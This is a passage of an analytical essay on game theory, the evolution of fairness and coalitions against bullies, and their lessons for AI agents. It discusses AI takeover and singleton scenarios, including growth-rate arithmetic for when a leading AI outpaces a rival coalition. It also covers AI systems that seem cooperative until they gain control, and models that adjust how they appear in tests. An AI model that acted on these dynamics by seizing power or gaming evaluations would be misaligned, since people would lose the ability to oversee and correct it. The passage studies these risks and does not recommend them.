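The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and later relied more on how their opponents had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to copying the opponent's last move. Because the games were repeated, the threat of retaliation could have supported cooperation even if the programs couldn't read each other's code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reading code helped.

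Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated selection among the three kinds of agent and found that readable code did not ensure that cooperative agents would survive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game where players collected coins and could hurt their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

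A smaller experiment tested whether programs could recognise similar partners without an exact match. Two agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar ones. Over ten games of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. When both had cooperated in the previous round, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. The agents' instructions also suggested ordinary reciprocity as a fallback, which probably explains some of this cooperation.

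### When the strategy is written in plain English

Glass's experiment tests transparency better because its players had no history with each other. Each of the nine strategies was a short English document. In each encounter, one player read the other's strategy, then either split 60 units equally or kept them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided which choice the choosing player's strategy required. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later matched 79 of its 81 decisions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched 78.

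Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so sharing lowered the first player's score by 0.68 points and raised the other's by 3.43. The strategies below include the three that scored highest and the two that ignored their partner.

| Strategy | Total score |
|---|---|
| Share with anyone who would share with you | 59.1 |
| Share with cooperators, but not with those who always share | 59.0 |
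| Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Always share | 48.1 |
| Always take | 40.4 |

Glass also calculated which strategies people would submit if they cared only about their own score, only about everyone's total, or about both. When all three kinds of people were present, they settled on almost the same few strategies. Glass concludes that a submitted strategy reveals almost nothing about the aims of the person who submitted it. So even a complete and honest description of what an agent will do may not reveal its motives.

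Two cooperative strategies can still conflict. The second strategy in the table takes from those who always share, because their generosity supports exploiters. The third takes from anyone who would take from those who always share, so the two take from each other even though both would share with ordinary cooperators.

The results also depend on Glass's assumptions. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would move units between the players without creating any gain. When two players each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their strategies. For FairBot, Löb's theorem implies that two copies will cooperate, but here Claude chose sharing, which Glass thinks is probably what the strategy's author intended. A less charitable judge could have chosen taking.

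### What AI systems can show each other

Tennenholtz's players can trust what they read because a shared computer runs exactly the programs they submitted. Barasz and colleagues consider this perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial feature of their own model. A company could show a partner one AI model and run another, or run the same model with secret instructions to defect. With the usual payoffs, the company gains from this deception unless partners discover it more than half the time, as with cheats among Frank's cooperators.

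Two companies could ask a trusted third party to run both systems. But a third party with this much control could probably also enforce a contract, so the systems would have less need to read each other's code.

Even the right weights would be hard to interpret. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast program code, which people can inspect and test, with "opaque neural weights". FairBot's rule fits in a sentence, whereas a large language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, none of which is an instruction to cooperate. Glass thinks formally verifying an arbitrary program by a hostile author is hopeless in practice, and a neural network is harder to interpret than most programs. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide to what it will do, as illustrated by the experiment on hidden misbehaviour that Lo and Zhao (2026) cite.

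Exact matching might be more practical, because two systems can check that their weights are identical without understanding them, though they would also have to compare their instructions. Cooperation based on such checks would be limited to copies of one model. People could not take part, because they have no code to compare.

For now, AI systems mostly have to judge one another by their behaviour. A caring agent and a program like PrudentBot would behave the same way with most partners. They would differ in how they treated a partner that always cooperated and could never retaliate, and developers could test for this. But Glass warns that a system may adjust how it appears in such tests.

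## Equality of power, coalitions and a single dominant AI

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to retaliate against us. Hume thought that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, so they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. Hume wrote that this would not be a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

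On Hume's account, the strong can be kind to the weak without being their equals. Justice, by which he means mainly rules about property and promises, exists because it is useful to the people who keep it, and the strong gain nothing from rules that protect those who can't hurt them. Hume's examples suggest that kindness is unreliable too. Europeans who thought themselves far superior to Native Americans abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them. Women did better, in Hume's view, because although men together had enough force to keep them in subjection, women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights.

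This section asks what makes the strong care about the weak. What the strong owe the weak is a separate dispute, in which many philosophers would say that Hume's weak creatures have a claim to justice whether or not they can enforce it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that people differ in strength and even more in intelligence, but nobody can dominate the others for long without help, because even the strongest person has to sleep. Hart called this *approximate equality* and thought that it, more than any other fact, makes mutual restraint necessary. It also makes punishment possible, because the people who support the rules can usually overpower those who break them. If a few people were vastly stronger, the weak would have to submit to them "on the best terms they could make". Hart saw something like this among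 states, whose strength differed so much that for centuries nobody could organise sanctions against the powerful ones.

An AI system doesn't sleep, but it needs chips and electricity that someone else may control. Hart also warned that a society can last while protecting only some of its members. Slave owners could be scrupulous with one another while treating their slaves as property. AI systems of roughly equal power might similarly develop rules that protected them but not people.

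### How foraging bands restrain the strong

Chimpanzees are roughly equal in Hart's sense too, yet they live in hierarchies. In a 1993 article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm wrote that the African great apes have marked hierarchies, as do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states, whereas most known bands of nomadic foragers are egalitarian.

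Boehm (1999) explains this in *Hierarchy in the Forest*. In his account, foragers still want to dominate. Their guiding maxim, as summed up in notes on the book from the American university SIUE, is "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." The weaker members of a band therefore join forces against anyone who tries to rise above them. Boehm calls this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, and according to a review in American Scientist, it takes constant vigilance and aggression to maintain.

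Bands often begin with ridicule to keep one member from dominating the others. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert insulted the meat that a successful hunter brought home, so that he wouldn't start to think of himself as a chief. If a man gives orders, the others can ignore him. If he persists, they can move away without him or drive him out, and as a last resort they kill him. Lee recorded that a !Kung community ambushed a man in daylight after he had killed three people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died, the women joined them in stabbing the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility.

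Boehm later argued that such sanctions changed human nature. In his theory, as Cofnas (2020) describes it in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, coalitions of the majority agreed on rules and enforced them together, which favoured the evolution of a conscience. People who couldn't control themselves lost allies, mates or their lives. It was safer not to want to bully at all, because misjudging what one could get away with might be fatal.

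Cofnas points out that this differs from ordinary natural selection because people chose the rules for a purpose. It resembles dog breeding, except that the band breeds itself. Its weakness, shared with other selection by visible behaviour, is that a band can punish only the domination it notices. It might therefore favour people who manipulate others quietly as well as people who have no wish to dominate them.

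### How far the evidence from foragers goes

Boehm compared published reports on dozens of small societies. The similarities among peoples who lived far apart are good evidence that bands can restrain bullies without police or courts, but weaker evidence about the distant past. Anthropologists seldom saw a killing themselves and mostly relied on what people remembered. By the time they arrived, many foragers lived in deserts and forests that farmers didn't want, and governments had begun to punish killings. In many bands, equality was also mostly limited to adult men.

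In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (2022), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki doubt that nearly all our ancestors lived in small egalitarian bands. Foragers with rich fisheries, such as those on the north-west coast of North America, settled in villages and had chiefs and slaves. Singh and Glowacki argue that people probably lived in many kinds of society before farming, some large, settled and unequal. If so, human dispositions evolved partly under hierarchy, which might help explain why people readily follow leaders as well as resent them.

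Boehm's account of conscience also requires that restraint was partly heritable and that sanctions affected how many children people had. Reports of ridicule and expulsion can't establish either.

### Killing bullies

The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives killing a larger role than Boehm does. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguishes *reactive* aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from *proactive* aggression, which is planned. People show much less reactive aggression within their own communities than chimpanzees do, but are very capable of planned killing.

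In his *execution hypothesis*, Wrangham attributes the difference to language. Once men could discuss a violent bully in secret, several of them could agree to kill him when he was defenceless, at little risk to themselves. Over some 300,000 years, such killings would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men. Wrangham notes that human skulls changed during this time in some of the ways that separate dogs from wolves, including shorter faces. But we can't tell from skulls who killed whom, and other pressures, such as women's choice of partners, could have favoured calmer men.

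The killings need not have been common. Suppose that 10 per cent of men are bullies, that sons take after their fathers, and that bands kill one bully in ten before he has children. If the surviving bullies have 5 per cent more children than other men, a bully has on average 0.9 × 1.05, or 0.945, children for every one that another man has. The share of bullies falls to 1 per cent after about 42 generations, a little over a thousand years. But if the survivors have 12 per cent more children, the average is 1.008 and bullying spreads despite the killings. The hypothesis depends on how much bullies gained from bullying and on whether bands killed them while they were young, and there are no good records of either.

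Even if Wrangham is right, this kind of selection need not have made people kind. The executioners had to be good at plotting and killing, so the process that made people calmer might also have made them better conspirators.

### Models of coalitions

Boehm and Wrangham describe people who want to bring a bully down. Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008) asked in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* whether equality could arise among individuals who only took sides in fights. They simulated groups of 10 to 30, giving each member a random fighting ability between 0 and 10 and a level of liking for each of the others. When two members fought, others who noticed might help the one they liked. Those who won together then liked each other more, opponents liked each other less, and all feelings faded with time.

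The strength of a coalition in the model is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number. This *square law* comes from military theory, and it makes a coalition's size matter much more than its members' individual ability. A lone fighter with an ability of 10 has a strength of 10. Three fighters, each with an ability of 3, have a strength of 3 × 3², or 27, so they win with a probability of 27/37, or 73 per cent. If strength were the sum of their abilities, they would have a strength of 9 and win only 47 per cent of the time.

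As groups became larger, or as members noticed more fights and remembered them longer, the simulations jumped from no alliances to very strong ones. When newcomers also inherited the friendships of a parent or role model, large alliances won more fights and gained more members. Within several generations, one alliance could include the whole group, and its members did about equally well despite very different abilities. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing intelligence could have pushed our ancestors across this threshold, though they note that nobody has established that apes and humans are on opposite sides of it.

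The universal alliance didn't always last. In some simulations, the largest alliance stayed fairly stable as long as at least one outsider remained for its members to fight. Once it had absorbed everyone, its members fought one another and it broke up.

The model also assumes part of its result. Members of a winning coalition share the benefit equally, or have an equal chance of getting it, so allies unsurprisingly end up equal. Some critics of the coalition theory doubt this, arguing that a coalition formed within a hierarchy will have its own hierarchy, and that overthrowing a bully will usually just put another in charge. Gavrilets and colleagues say that unequal sharing would be easy to add, but they didn't test it. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, objects more generally that earlier coalition models either fail to explain the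 variety of coalitions that animals form or assume implausibly fine-tuned decisions. The second complaint hardly applies to Gavrilets and colleagues, whose individuals don't consider who is likely to win. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similar sudden change to equality and connects it with language, which the affinities in the 2008 model leave out.

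In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), Gavrilets asks why an onlooker would evolve to help a bully's victim. In the model, stronger individuals take resources from weaker ones and so have more offspring. Onlookers also compete with the bully, so they can lose when he gains resources.

In a simplified example, a bully, a victim and an onlooker each have 3 units of food, and their chances of reproducing are proportional to the square of their food. Each therefore starts with one third of the group's expected reproduction. If the bully takes 2 units from the victim, the bully has 5, the onlooker 3 and the victim 1, and the squares are 25, 9 and 1. The onlooker's share of reproduction falls from 33 to 26 per cent, even though it still has all its food. In a group of 30, the same theft would reduce an onlooker's share only from 3.33 to 3.24 per cent. If reproduction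 rose in simple proportion to food, the onlooker would lose nothing.

Gavrilets found that a genetic tendency to help victims can spread for this reason if coalitions are effective against bullies. In Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013), he said that "pure selfish tendencies" could drive the emergence of helping, empathy and moral values. The model supports the claim about helping. That a tendency to intervene leads to empathy is a further hypothesis, since a creature could intervene only because it resents the bully.

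Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, describe how small, fairly equal groups of foragers gave way to much larger and more stratified groups after the arrival of farming. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that control of weapons, food and information made individuals far more unequal in power and made the size of a coalition less important. AI could again make power more unequal and coalition size less important, because someone with enough computing power could run a very large number of capable agents and would need few human allies.

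### Stronger than each rival and stronger than all of them

The strongest member of a band can beat any other member one-on-one and still lose to the rest acting together. Millidge made the same distinction about AI systems. How much protection a coalition of weaker systems offers depends on how quickly the leading system pulls ahead.

Suppose that ten agents start with equal power. One doubles its power every three months and the other nine double theirs every six. The leader is stronger than any single rival almost immediately. After a year it has 16 times its original power and each rival has 4 times, so the leader is four times as strong as each of them but less than half as strong as all nine, who have 36 between them. The leader overtakes their sum after *t* months, when

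2<sup>*t*/3</sup> = 9 × 2<sup>*t*/6</sup>.

Dividing both sides by 2<sup>*t*/6</sup> gives 2<sup>*t*/6</sup> = 9, so *t* is about 19 months. The rivals have that long to notice the danger and agree to act. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Months until the leader is stronger than the opposing coalition |
|---|---|
| Original example | 19 |
| Coordination costs waste half of the rivals' combined power | 13 |
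| Three of the nine rivals side with the leader | 10 |
| Each of the leader's doublings takes a fifth less time than the one before | 10 |
| The leader doubles its power every four months | 38 |
| The leader doubles its power every five months | 95 |
| Coalitions gain strength by the square law | 38 |

Rivals have trouble coordinating partly because negotiation takes time, they distrust one another, and each is tempted to let the others do the fighting. The leader can also offer them deals. If four of the nine rivals side with it, the two sides start out equal, but the leader's coalition is stronger from then on.

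The calculation wrongly treats power as a single number. Nine companies with weaker AI systems might still control the only factory that makes the leader's chips. A leader with half its rivals' resources might win by attacking first.

In other cases the leader never gets far enough ahead. Suppose all ten agents double their power every three months, but the other nine are always three months behind because they copy the leader. The leader is then always twice as strong as each rival, but the nine together are four and a half times as strong as the leader. The leader would need to be about nine and a half months ahead to match their combined power.

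### How a single agent could take control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and no rival able to threaten it. The agency could be an AI system, a dictator or a democratic world government, and it may rule well or badly. A *multipolar outcome* is a lasting situation with several independent powers, none of them dominant.

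Rapid self-improvement could produce a singleton if an AI system became good at AI research. The system could build a better successor, which would do the next round of research faster. In the table, shortening each doubling by a fifth cuts the rivals' time to respond from 19 months to 10. Shortages of chips and electricity might slow this down, as might experiments that take a fixed time to run, and rivals might copy the results.

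Agents could also form a singleton by merging, as described earlier, without one defeating the others. The terms of the merger would depend on what each agent could bargain for when it joined.

A person, a company or an AI system could instead seize power, perhaps without a large technological lead. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can disobey. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were obedient AI systems would depend far less on people's cooperation. Foragers resist would-be chiefs by disobeying or deserting them, but these tactics would do little to threaten such a ruler.

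### What would happen to restraint

Once no coalition can punish an agent, selection no longer favours restraint in it. Suppose that a bully gains 2 from each act of bullying and loses 10 if punished. Bullying then brings a net gain on average only if others punish it less than one time in five. A single dominant AI has no chance of being punished, so any gain would be enough to favour bullying.

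However, a trait doesn't disappear just because selection for it ends. Birds that settled on islands without predators often lost the ability to fly, but only over many generations in which birds that put less energy into wings did better. A singleton has no competitors that could replace it by putting fewer resources into kindness. It can also copy itself exactly, and if it cares about fairness, it has a reason not to turn itself into something that doesn't. Its values might therefore last longer than they would under the harsh competition that Millidge's opponents fear. Cruel or pointless values might last just as long, and nobody would be able to correct them.

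Whether a dominant AI continued to behave well would depend on why it had behaved well before. An agent that cared about its partners and one that only feared retaliation might behave identically until they gained control, so people could find out which kind they had only when it was too late to do anything about it.

Many kings treated their subjects brutally, even though human genes had changed little by the time farming made kings possible. This is a reason to doubt that a conscience that evolved among equals reliably restrains someone who no longer has equals. The evidence is imperfect, though, because brutal people may have been more likely to become kings, and most kings had rivals to fear.

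Today's AI systems also learn restraint differently from foragers. A developer can retrain or delete a model without the agreement of a coalition of other models, so the developer is more like a master to the model than a band of equals. The model might learn to care about people, but it might also learn only to defer to whoever controls its training. Deference would do little to protect people if the model came to control its own training.

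### How far apart AI developers are

Tests of released AI models suggest that no developer is currently far ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time gap between *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka looked for when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines scores from many tests.

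On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Lags at release show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

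Other measurements also show gaps of months. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can train on public questions or on others like them.

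The leading models from several developers also have similar scores. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports October scores on another Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi scored 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

These numbers are evidence that no company's released models outclass everyone else's yet, but they measure only part of what matters for parity. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a developer planning to seize power would have good reason to keep its best model private.

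The same lag in months also means a larger gap in power when progress is faster. If power doubled every three months, a rival three months behind would have half the leader's power. If it doubled every month, the rival would have one eighth, and if it doubled every three weeks, about one twentieth. In that last case, the leader would be stronger than nine such rivals together, even though their releases would still be only three months behind.

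Test scores measure what one copy of a model can do, but the number of copies someone can run depends on their chips and electricity. Someone who downloads Kimi's weights gets the same model as Moonshot but not its data centres. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers might also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. It treats the long-term gap between open and closed models as more about economics than ability.

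We also can't tell from the scores whether the trailing developers, or their AI systems, would act together against the leader. If many of the weaker companies used copies of one model, nine apparent rivals might behave more like one. And even if the gap between AI systems were narrow, the gap between all of them and people could be very wide. People could then be in the position of Hume's creatures even if no AI system ever dominated the others.

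## Changing places and the origin of fairness

Coalitions restrain strong people by threatening them, but a strong person might also hold back because they expect to be weak one day. A hunter who brings home an antelope this week may bring home nothing next week, and will then be glad of a rule that makes lucky hunters share.

Suppose that two people divide ten units of food every day, and each day one of them is strong enough to take nine. They can let this happen, or follow a rule of splitting the food equally. Someone who will be the stronger one with probability *q* gets an average of

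9*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 8*q*

without the rule and 5 with it, so the rule gives them more food when *q* is below one half. But one person's *q* can be below one half only if the other's is above it, so the rule can't increase the average amount that both of them get.

The rule can still benefit both people, because food is worth more to a hungry person. If the benefit of food is the square root of the amount, an equal split is worth about 2.24 to each person, while nine units are worth 3 and one unit is worth 1. The average without the rule is 1 + 2*q*, so the rule is better when *q* is below about 0.62. Both people prefer it if each is the stronger one between 38 and 62 per cent of the time. Someone who is certain to stay strong loses from the rule, getting 2.24 instead of 3.

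### Sharing food as insurance

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) summarises a theory of fairness from his book *Natural Justice*. The theory starts from sharing food as insurance against hunger. A vampire bat is likely to die if it goes without blood for about sixty hours. Bats that have fed will bring up some blood for a hungry neighbour, even an unrelated one, and are much more likely to do so for a bat that has helped them before. Binmore thinks that our ancestors shared food for similar reasons.

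No court enforces agreements between bats, so the bats have to enforce them themselves. Binmore relies on the *folk theorem* of game theory to explain how this can work. If players are patient, can watch one another and expect to keep meeting, the threat of punishment lets them sustain the same range of outcomes, fair or unfair, that Tennenholtz found for readable programs.

The folk theorem allows too many arrangements, however. In one of Binmore's examples, Adam and Eve must choose separately between a boxing match and the ballet. Adam gets 2 and Eve gets 1 if they both go to the boxing, the payoffs are reversed if they both go to the ballet, and each gets nothing if they go to different places. They could go to the boxing every time, or alternate and average 1.5 each. Both arrangements are stable, so they need a way to choose between them. A leader could choose for them, but Binmore believes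 our foraging ancestors had no leaders and that evolution gave them a sense of fairness instead.

### From one's own bad luck to someone else's

The philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* that just rules are the ones people would choose in an *original position*, where they didn't know who they would be in the society they were designing. Binmore thinks people find this idea appealing because they already use something like it to settle small everyday questions, such as who washes the dishes.

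Food sharing could have prepared people to use the original position. Two foragers agreeing to share don't know which of them will be unlucky tomorrow, so each has to consider the agreement from both sides. The original position requires a further step, because Adam has to imagine being Eve, though he knows he never will be. Binmore guesses that family life supplied this step. People already gave weight to their relatives' interests, and they sometimes treated unrelated people as if they were family. This mistake lasted where it happened to produce a stable arrangement.

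Binmore also uses the prospect of changing places to explain why people usually punish members of their own group mildly. The next offender might be a friend, a relative or oneself. Rulers sent the defeated Napoleon to Elba because they could all imagine being overthrown. By contrast, comfortable Californians, who never expect to commit a crime such as stealing a pizza, supported a law with very harsh sentences for a third offence.

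### Agreements that nobody enforces

The economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would be, but he reached a different conclusion from Rawls. Suppose Adam and Eve have ten units of food, and each unit gives Adam a benefit of 1 or Eve a benefit of 3. Giving everything to Eve produces a benefit of 30, or an average of 15 for someone who is equally likely to be either person. Giving Adam 7.5 units and Eve 2.5 produces a benefit of 7.5 for each. Harsanyi's people would choose the first division because its average is higher, while Rawls's would choose the second to protect whoever ends up worst off.

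Binmore argues that Harsanyi is right only if somebody enforces the agreement. Once Adam learns that he is Adam, he has no reason to give up all his food. Harsanyi assumes that a moral commitment would hold Adam to the agreement, and Rawls assumes that a natural duty would, but Binmore thinks neither assumption is justified. If both people must be willing to keep the agreement after they learn who they are, Binmore's analysis leads to a division much like the one Rawls defends.

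In this theory, fairness is a way of balancing power and can't replace it. Fairness therefore wouldn't restrain an agent that nobody could punish, and neither would justice as Hume describes it.

In Binmore's account, foragers share food mostly because others would punish them if they didn't, and they hide it when they think they can get away with it. His theory therefore explains why people agree about fair shares better than it explains why someone would leave a fair share for a stranger when nobody was watching.

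The economist Paul Seabright (2006) objects in *The evolution of fairness norms* that if foragers watched one another well enough to prevent cheating, intuitions about justice would have given them no advantage. Binmore's partial answer is that even perfect monitoring leaves people with many stable arrangements to choose from. But people could use a shared sense of fairness to choose one without caring about fairness, just as drivers keep to one side of the road without caring which side.

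Robert Sugden, another economist, makes a related objection in a reply printed with Binmore's lecture. When two drivers reach a crossroads, the first to arrive usually goes first. Sugden follows this rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and he considers it unfair when they don't. He doesn't imagine being the other driver or work out what they both would have agreed to. Binmore accepts that most social norms develop gradually in this way, but thinks that Rawls and Harsanyi discovered something special about norms of fairness.

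Sugden's explanation is simpler and fits the crossroads better. If it is also right about larger questions, people could come to regard almost any common convention as fair, and a language model could learn such conventions from human writing without changing places with anyone.

### Why taking turns is not enough

Taking turns at being strong doesn't by itself make individuals behave fairly, because someone who shares today can't make others share tomorrow. The *ultimatum game*, which has the same rules as the earlier example of the angry responder, shows this. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Purely selfish players would settle on an offer close to nothing, but in experiments with people, most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent, and about half of responders refuse offers below 30 per cent.

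Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, simulated a population of 100 players evolving as they played this game. Each player inherited an amount to offer and a minimum to accept, with small random changes, and left offspring in proportion to its winnings. Everyone played both roles equally often, about 50 times each per generation. Offers still fell close to zero, because a player who refused a low offer gave up money and the next proposer didn't know about the refusal.

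The result changed when proposers could learn which offers a responder had accepted before. A responder who accepted one unit out of ten then risked low offers from everyone who heard about it, while one who refused could expect better offers later. When enough players heard about each deal, offers rose to nearly half.

A simpler version of the model shows how even unreliable information helps. Fair players offer four units and refuse anything less, while stingy players offer one and accept anything. Without information, fair players do better than stingy ones only when they make up more than 40 per cent of the population. Even above that level, more tolerant players, who offer four but would accept one, do just as well among fair players. They can become common by chance, and stingy players can then exploit them. If fair and tolerant players both offer an average of two units less to someone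 known to accept one, fair players need to make up only 20 per cent of the population to do better than stingy ones.

The model is stronger evidence that reputation raises offers than that it leads to an equal split. Nowak and colleagues allowed only strategies in which players kept at least as much when proposing as they demanded when responding. They note that without this restriction, responders with well-known demands could end up with almost everything. Critics therefore argue that offers stop at half only because of the restriction.

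### Leaving for a better partner

The critics explain equal shares differently. In *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), Baumard, André and Sperber trace fairness to people's choice of whom to cooperate with. Someone who takes too much will lose partners to people who offer a better deal. So how much a person can demand depends on their *outside option*, meaning what they could get by leaving.

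In an earlier model by André and Baumard, the proposer is chosen at random each time two people meet. Someone who refuses an offer can therefore expect half of the next sum on average. If finding a new partner takes almost no effort, nobody will accept much less than half now. Changing places does produce fairness here, because people who can leave don't have to accept a bad deal and wait for their turn to propose.

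Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, simulated partnerships in which the same individuals were always the stronger partner and always proposed the division. Offers to weaker partners still rose to nearly half when finding another partner was quick compared with the length of a partnership, but stronger partners kept almost everything when it was slow.

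A weak person can get half because they can also deal with other weak people. Suppose that half the population is weak, and that refusing an offer costs someone 10 per cent of what their next deal would bring. Call the average value of a weak person's deal *v*. Half the time they meet a strong partner, who offers just enough to stop them leaving, or 0.9*v*. Otherwise they meet another weak person, and on average each gets 5 of the ten units. So

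*v* = ½(0.9*v*) + ½(5),

which makes *v* about 4.5 and the strong partner's offer about 4.1. The table gives the offer under other conditions, calculated in the same way.

| Cost of refusing, as a share of the next deal | Roles decided by chance | Strong always propose, half the population is weak | Strong always propose, 5 per cent are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 per cent | 4.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
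| 1 per cent | 4.95 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

Changing places makes fairness easier to sustain, but it isn't necessary if weak individuals lose little by leaving a partner. Debove and colleagues point out that this result would not hold if strong individuals could stop weak ones from cooperating with one another. They think stopping them would usually take too much effort, because the strong would have to spend most of their time guarding their partners. The model also assumes that two weak individuals produce as much together as a weak one and a strong one.

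When partners contribute different amounts, the same process leads to unequal shares. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) describes a later model in which some individuals produced twice as much as others. When changing partners was easy, the more productive partner ended up with 66 per cent of what they made together and the less productive one with 33 per cent. Partners who produced the same amount split it equally.

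### What people do when they can choose partners

In earlier experiments, people competing for partners were often too generous or too selfish to divide things fairly, depending on which side had more choice. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) combined a behavioural experiment with simulations and a mathematical model, and found that choosing partners led to fair division only when people had equally good outside options. This is compatible with the model of strong and weak individuals, because when moving is easy, the weak have alternatives nearly as good as those of the strong.

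People also seem to consider whether a partner's position will last, since a partner's current wealth is less useful if it may soon disappear. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, had people choose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. They generally preferred the fair one, especially when wealth was likely to change.

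But choice can also leave the weak with worse partners. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* (2022) describes an experiment with 336 people in groups of eight. Some had more money to contribute than others, and some people's contributions were worth more. When people could choose their partners, those with both advantages worked almost exclusively with one another, and the gap between rich and poor widened. According to the journal version, cooperation held steady among people who could choose but declined among those who couldn't. So people can treat their partners well even as their society becomes more unequal, if the strong mostly choose one another.

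### AI systems that play both sides

An AI system that knows it will stay strong doesn't need insurance against becoming weak. For example, an agent that sets the terms of a marketplace for its owner may never have to sell anything there. In the calculation at the start of this section, its *q* is 1, so it always gets less by sharing equally. It might still share because customers could leave, or because its developer trained it to care about fairness.

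Partner choice might protect weaker AI agents better than it protects people. Software can contact thousands of possible partners with almost no time or effort, which favours equal division as long as no powerful company controls who can deal with whom. But a rule that divides rewards in proportion to contributions would give people little if they contributed little. If a person produced one unit and an AI system produced 99, the person would get 1 per cent.

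Many AI systems change places. Copies of one model can act as the buyer in one negotiation and the seller in another, or as a manager and its subordinate. They have an advantage over foragers, because a rule built into the weights applies to both sides at once, while a forager who decides to share can't make anyone else do the same.

A developer could not teach fairness through *self-play*, in which a model practises against copies of itself, just by rewarding the model for its average score in both roles. Any complete division of ten units gives the two sides an average of 5, so a model that takes nine whenever it is strong earns the same average reward as one that always splits equally. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, and has no equivalent of hunger to make the ninth unit worth less than the second.

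Developers could give a model an incentive to split equally by rewarding the square root of each side's share. An equal split of ten units would then earn an average of 2.24 per side, and a nine-to-one split would earn an average of 2. Developers could also train the model with responders that refuse unfair offers. If responders refused an offer of two units half the time, a proposer would average 4 units by offering two and 5 by offering an equal split that was always accepted.

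If training instead rewards each side for its own score, the model can learn to bargain hard in both roles, because its instructions specify its role. In the coin game that Piche and colleagues used, chance decided which player valued the coins more, so the models often changed places, but they still learned to demand everything. The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment alternated between giving and receiving, and only the Claude populations became more generous on average.

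A model that plays both sides may also fail to treat the other side's position as one it could occupy. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) used a single model as both buyer and seller, in conversations of up to four turns. It draws on theories in which a language model plays whatever character its prompt describes. If these theories are right, a model told to act as a buyer will pursue that buyer's aims, and sharing weights with the seller need not change that.

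Researchers can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its role. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) scores each side by its share of the possible gain. If a buyer would pay up to 80 and a seller would accept as little as 60, a price of 65 gives the buyer 75 per cent of the gain and the seller 25 per cent. The seller names the first price, which may give it an advantage, so a model could get a larger share as seller without bargaining harder.

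*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varies these advantages across 2,160 negotiations among agents running on nine models. It changes which side proposes first, whether the buyer faces high or low demand, and how patient each side is. Buyers and sellers receive different instructions, so their shares reflect those instructions as well as any tendency of the model.

An experiment of this kind could test Binmore's idea if researchers told some strong agents that they might be weak in the next round and told others that they would always be strong. If agents shared only when they might become weak, they would be treating fairness as insurance. If they also shared when they would always be strong, they would need some other reason, which might be concern for their partners, a habit learned from human writing, or a suspicion that researchers were watching.

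## Selection between groups and competition between AI developers

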